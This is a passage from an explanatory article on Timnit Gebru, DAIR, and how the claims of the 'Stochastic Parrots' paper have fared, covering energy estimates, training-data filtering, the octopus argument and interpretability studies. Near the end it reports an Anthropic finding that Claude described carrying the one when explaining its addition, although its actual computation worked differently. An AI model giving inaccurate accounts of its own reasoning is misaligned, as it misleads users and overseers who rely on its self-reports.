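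| Commit to academic freedom and give clear rules for review | Google promised firmer guidance, but also gave lawyers and product teams more say over sensitive or commercial research |
| Punish nobody for supporting Gebru | Google fired Mitchell, giving other reasons |

Google acted on Gebru's complaint that managers were not held to account for hiring so few women. Dean said that progress on diversity would now count in top executives' performance reviews.

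On research, Google moved away from what the protesters wanted. The guidance may have spared authors some late surprises, but it also brought people with a commercial interest in a project into it earlier. Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. In May 2021 Dean admitted to a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Soon afterwards, Google announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

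### An institute outside the industry

By June 2021 Gebru was raising money for an independent institute modelled on the Ethical AI team and Black in AI. She wanted researchers to have a choice other than "Do I get paid by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google?"

There is good evidence from medicine that funding affects published research. Young and colleagues cite a broad survey of reviews of drug trials, which found that company sponsorship contributes significantly to the publication of results that suit the sponsor. The trials themselves can be rigorous, but bias comes from which results the researchers publish and how they interpret them. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI ethics, but a company that decides which of its employees' papers may appear has at least as much opportunity to be selective.

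DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, opened on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google cut off Gebru's account. It started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Hanna left Google to become its director of research in early 2022. DAIR still depends on funders with their own priorities, but they don't sell the technology it studies, and none of them employs its staff.

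The institute looks for projects among people affected by a technology, and often has them do the research. Its first fellow, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in a South African township, one of the segregated districts where the apartheid government forced Black people to live. Official statistics put townships in the same category as wealthy suburbs, which makes it hard to see whether the gap between the two is still widening. Sefala, Gebru and their collaborators combined land-use maps and the coordinates of buildings with 6,768 satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017. They labelled each pixel as wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential or vacant land, creating the first public dataset for tracking how these neighbourhoods change. The team worked on a small budget, while datasets a seventh of the size had cost more than $1 million to label. The project also shows that Gebru does not object to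 machine learning as such, since a main use of the labels is to train software to recognise neighbourhoods.

DAIR runs the Data Workers' Inquiry with partners in Germany. In it, people who label training data or moderate content investigate their own workplaces. They began publishing in 2024, and describe low pay, insecure contracts and the psychological effects of watching violent material all day. Workers can find out things that an outside researcher would probably never hear. But the participants chose to take part, so their accounts can't establish how common these conditions are across the industry.

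Gebru still sees funding as the main problem. When Satyanarayana (2026) asked her in *Timnit Gebru* what needed to change in American science, Gebru said its incentives had to be "decoupled from corporations or the military". One organization she looks to as a model is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. DAIR has tried to adopt some of its practices.

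### Gebru and the argument over extinction

In September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, an annual prize, often called the "Alternative Nobel", from a Stockholm foundation. The jury chose two women and two organisations from 200 nominations, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Gebru's citation reads "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". Her book *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, which she calls "a memoir & manifesto", was available to preorder in August 2026.

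She has used the attention to argue against the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2016, before she worked at Google, she had already written that she wasn't worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". She now thinks that talk of extinction also serves AI companies. In a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that executives market their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She said the executives also lobby to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

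In November she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the companies' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, similarly said that year that concerns like Gebru's were less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

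Gebru's explanation based on commercial motives does not easily explain Hinton's argument, because he had given up his job at an AI company before he made it. Her explanation is also flexible enough to fit opposite decisions. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up talk of catastrophe because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Companies may well exaggerate a danger for profit, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Her demand that companies be liable under existing law doesn't depend on the answer, so someone who shares Hinton's fears could support it too.

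## How the paper's claims have fared, 2021 to 2026

Scholars began to dispute the paper's argument before the conference met. Yoav Goldberg, who researches language processing at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, had read the early draft, thought the final version much better, and agreed with most of it. But in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) objected that the question in the title, whether language models can be too big, is the wrong one. He argued that small models can also learn from bad data, can be just as racist or sexist, and are no easier to interpret. He worried that people who focused on size would conclude that small models were safe.

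Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the amount of training data, which is how Bender and colleagues define it in their introduction. Goldberg answered that the paper still showed only that a lot of text doesn't guarantee good text. He saw no reason to think a large amount of good data would be worse than a small amount.

Goldberg was mostly right about bias, but at least two of the paper's arguments do depend on size. A team can document a small dataset much more easily than half a trillion words, and attackers extracted more training data from larger models. One of Goldberg's readers added that if a model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers would have a far better chance of working out how.

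Goldberg also complained that the paper presented a political position without labelling it as one. He read it as saying that a good model should not reproduce slurs or phrases like "woman doctor", even where people use them. He pointed out that a model trained without slurs can't recognise them, and that scholars who study old texts need a model that reflects the prejudices in them. Some readers replied that the paper only describes what can go wrong when such output reaches the public. Goldberg accepted that this was a possible reading and added it to his post.

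Lissack (2021) was much harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, which he wrote before the paper's final version came out. He called the paper's ethics "lacking" and its handling of evidence sloppy. Goldberg thought Lissack had made a similar point about one-sidedness but did not agree with all of his critique.

### Cost

In April 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* corrected the best-known number in "Stochastic Parrots", 284 tonnes. Its nine authors, from Google and Berkeley, included Jeff Dean, who had complained that the "Stochastic Parrots" draft ignored gains in efficiency, and David So, who had worked on the architecture search behind the figure.

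To save money, the researchers running the search tested candidate designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, and this produced the 18.7-fold error. Google's unusually efficient hardware and data centres account for the rest of the 88-fold gap. The search emitted about 3.2 tonnes. Developers could also reuse the design it found, which saved 48.5 tonnes when Google trained Meena, a chatbot.

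Bender and colleagues could hardly have known this, because the correction relied on Google's own records and came out a month after the conference. It also weakened their case less than the factor of 88 suggests. The paper had picked a bad example, but the models it warned about were already producing emissions on that scale. By the same study's estimate, training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost twice the figure the study had corrected.

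Dean's point about efficiency holds up too. The Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a seventh of the energy to train, because it used only 0.1 per cent of its parameters on each word. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to energy use, as Goldberg had said.

The paper's remark that using a model may take more energy than training it has held up better than the paper's numbers. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* already cited industry estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning computing went on running models. In 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. OpenAI told Axios that July that users were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion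 prompts a day. At Altman's figure, about a day and a half of those prompts would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did.

A single query uses little electricity by household standards, since 0.34 watt-hours would run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. But these figures are the companies' own averages, and they are a poor guide to how much an agent uses when it works on a task for hours.

In 2021 Dean and his co-authors wrote that the long-feared explosion in data-centre energy use "has not materialized". Four years later the International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Data centres do much besides AI, but the agency named AI as the main reason for the growth. Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that the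 AI data centres aren't really necessary, which is a judgement about the models' worth that energy figures can't settle.

### Data

The paper had inferred that training data leaves people out, based on who uses the web and how developers filter it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), including Mitchell, tested part of that inference in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They rebuilt C4, the filtered collection of web pages used to train the Switch Transformer, with and without its list of banned words, and compared the two versions.

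The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which held a fifth of the text. The researchers sorted a sample of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the sampled documents, were mostly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

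They then used software trained on tweets to guess the variety of English in each document.

| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The software can misjudge a web page, since people tweet differently from how they write elsewhere, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this wide. The pages were also skewed geographically, with slightly over half coming from servers in the United States. For every 1,000 pages on US servers, there were 34 on servers in India and 0.3 on servers in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Servers aren't always in the same country as the writers, so this is a rough measure.

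All of this evidence supports the paper's claim about exclusion, but it does not test the stronger claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population. Dodge and colleagues found that words near "Jewish" in C4 were more often positive than words near "Arab", and that a model trained on C4 showed the same preference when it answered questions. They did not show that the pattern in the data caused the model's preference.

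The study also complicates the idea of documentation debt. A small team described C4's 156 billion words and word fragments after the dataset had been built. They could do so only because Google had published the code for rebuilding it, and they still couldn't tell who had written the text.

Few developers now disclose much about their training data. In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford and other universities, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they collected it from. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The summary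 falls far short of the documentation the paper recommended, but it makes part of that recommendation a legal requirement.

### The octopus

The paper's most disputed claim is that language models work "without any reference to meaning". The argument for it comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which Weil calls "the octopus paper" in her profile of Bender for *New York* magazine.

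Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk, such as A describing a sunset, by sending the sort of thing B used to send. Then A invents a catapult for throwing coconuts, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it can't build the catapult or even picture it. It can reply "Cool idea, great job!", and A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to use them as a defence, and the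 octopus can't give a useful answer.

The story illustrates Bender and Koller's argument that no system can learn meaning from form alone, since they define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. In her lecture slides, Bender adds that babies don't learn a language from television or radio but need people to interact with.

The octopus argument combines two claims, and experiments can test only the first. The first is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when it meets something new. The second follows from the definition, so it would hold even if the octopus gave A perfect advice.

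Other linguists define meaning differently. In an interview quoted by New Savanna's *uncle noam got it wrong in new york* (2023), Christopher Manning of Stanford called Bender's view narrow and the "standard 20th-century philosophy-of-language position". He prefers to describe a word's meaning by the contexts in which people use it. By that standard, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment was learning meanings. Manning admitted that he finds meaning difficult to define.

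### How the phrase spread

Quanta Magazine (2025) recalled that its 2019 report on BERT never used the words "large language model". The argument over stochastic parrots became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within days of the release, Altman tweeted, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the tweet as an attempt to weaken a description that undermined his claims for his product. She also responded to it in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, saying that people do reuse other people's phrases but have reasons for doing so.

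The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon came to stand for almost any doubt about AI. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the claim survives because nobody defined it clearly, so evidence refutes some versions but not others. That seems right, because people who call a model a parrot may mean that it copies, that it has no picture of the world, or that it isn't trying to communicate. Any one of these could be true of a model without the others being true.

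### Training beyond prediction

The paper described models that learned by predicting text. Developers in 2026 still start with this training, but they then add further stages.

In one kind of training, people compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In another kind, the model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as sums or programming tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this second kind of training alone raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

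The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment got no such feedback. Nobody told it which replies A had found helpful, and it never found out whether a catapult had worked. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its data included more than form. When a model is trained on whether its programs pass their tests, it gets some information from outside the text, though of a narrow kind.

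Bender accepts that human feedback matters, but she describes the ratings as human labour, often badly paid, which companies then pass off as machine intelligence. She writes that chatbots are still, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". Her point about labour is fair, but it does not show that the ratings fail to improve a model's performance at its task.

### Do models copy?

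Language models sometimes repeat their training text, and attackers have extracted passages of it word for word. Dodge and colleagues found that C4, a training dataset, contained between 2 and 25 per cent of the correct answers to tests of summarising and similar tasks verbatim, so a model could score well by remembering them. This supports the paper's suspicion of high test scores.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Nobody had written this proof before, so copying can't explain it. It also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

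That result is also hard to reconcile with Bender's claim in a November 2024 lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that students might as well ask a Magic 8 ball (The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). She had a point about text prediction, which rewards a likely sentence whether or not it is true. But training on checkable answers rewards correct ones, and a long proof is very unlikely to be valid by chance.

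The proof is weaker evidence about meaning. Lean checks a proof by applying rules to symbols, so a system that handled only form could in principle write one. But the expectation that such a system would be stuck as soon as it met something new has proved wrong.

Models do rely heavily on existing work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any of them. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that, in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt. This is a weakness in originality and judgement that many human researchers share, and it is very different from repeating sentences.

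### Do they represent the world?

The cleanest experiment used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and each move can flip the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on millions of games written as lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned to suggest legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening they had removed from the training data, which memorised games can't explain.

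They then trained a second, much smaller program to read the network's internal values and classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random parameters. Next they changed the internal values so that one disc appeared to have flipped. The network's suggestions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game. So the network had a representation of the board and was using it to choose moves.

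The Othello result refutes the general claim that a system trained on sequences of symbols can't form a model of what the symbols describe. It doesn't show that chatbots have a good model of the real world, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while the web describes the world partially and often wrongly.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar when they traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento.

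The researchers also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before writing the second line, the model had activated "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A program that stitched words together haphazardly would not have selected possible endings in advance. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these are examples of what the model can do and not a full account of how it works.

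Bender debated whether language models understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on 25 March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she called understanding an extraordinary claim that nobody can verify while companies hide the training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't prove understanding, and said one could judge it only by probing a system in conversation. Neither test is ideal, because the paper warned readers not to trust fluent conversation, and research on a model's internals doesn't always need the training data. In her 2026 article, Bender asks for a theory of how these systems produce better results than chance, which tracing studies have begun to develop.

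### Do they intend to communicate?

None of this shows that a model intends to communicate anything. Planning a rhyme involves a kind of aim, but only about which word to produce. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, went through the paper's definition line by line and drew the same distinction. He notes that much of the training data consists of people sharing thoughts with each other, so a model learns the form of such sharing without having a thought to share.

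He had the most trouble with the paper's claim that the text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because human feedback trains a model to suit an imagined reader. Whether that counts as a model of a mind depends on how strictly one defines the term. A form letter is also written for an imagined reader, but it can't adjust if the actual reader is confused.

Anthropic's study offers some evidence for Bender's view. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The tracing showed that it had worked out a rough total and the last digit separately, then combined them. Its explanation resembled one a person would give, but it did not describe what the model had done. Taking it as a sincere account would be the mistake that "Stochastic Parrots" describes.

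Bender traces that mistake to ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned people's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. According to the museum's paraphrase, Bubeck also said in the debate that treating chatbots as human was "not great".

It is harder to say whether a model intends to communicate when it is an agent, which pursues a goal through many steps and may exchange messages with other models. In *on flocks*, a piece in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for such systems and prefers to speak of "stochastic flocks". An agent that asks its user for a missing file has a use for the answer, but philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as intending to communicate, and no experiment so far has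 settled it.
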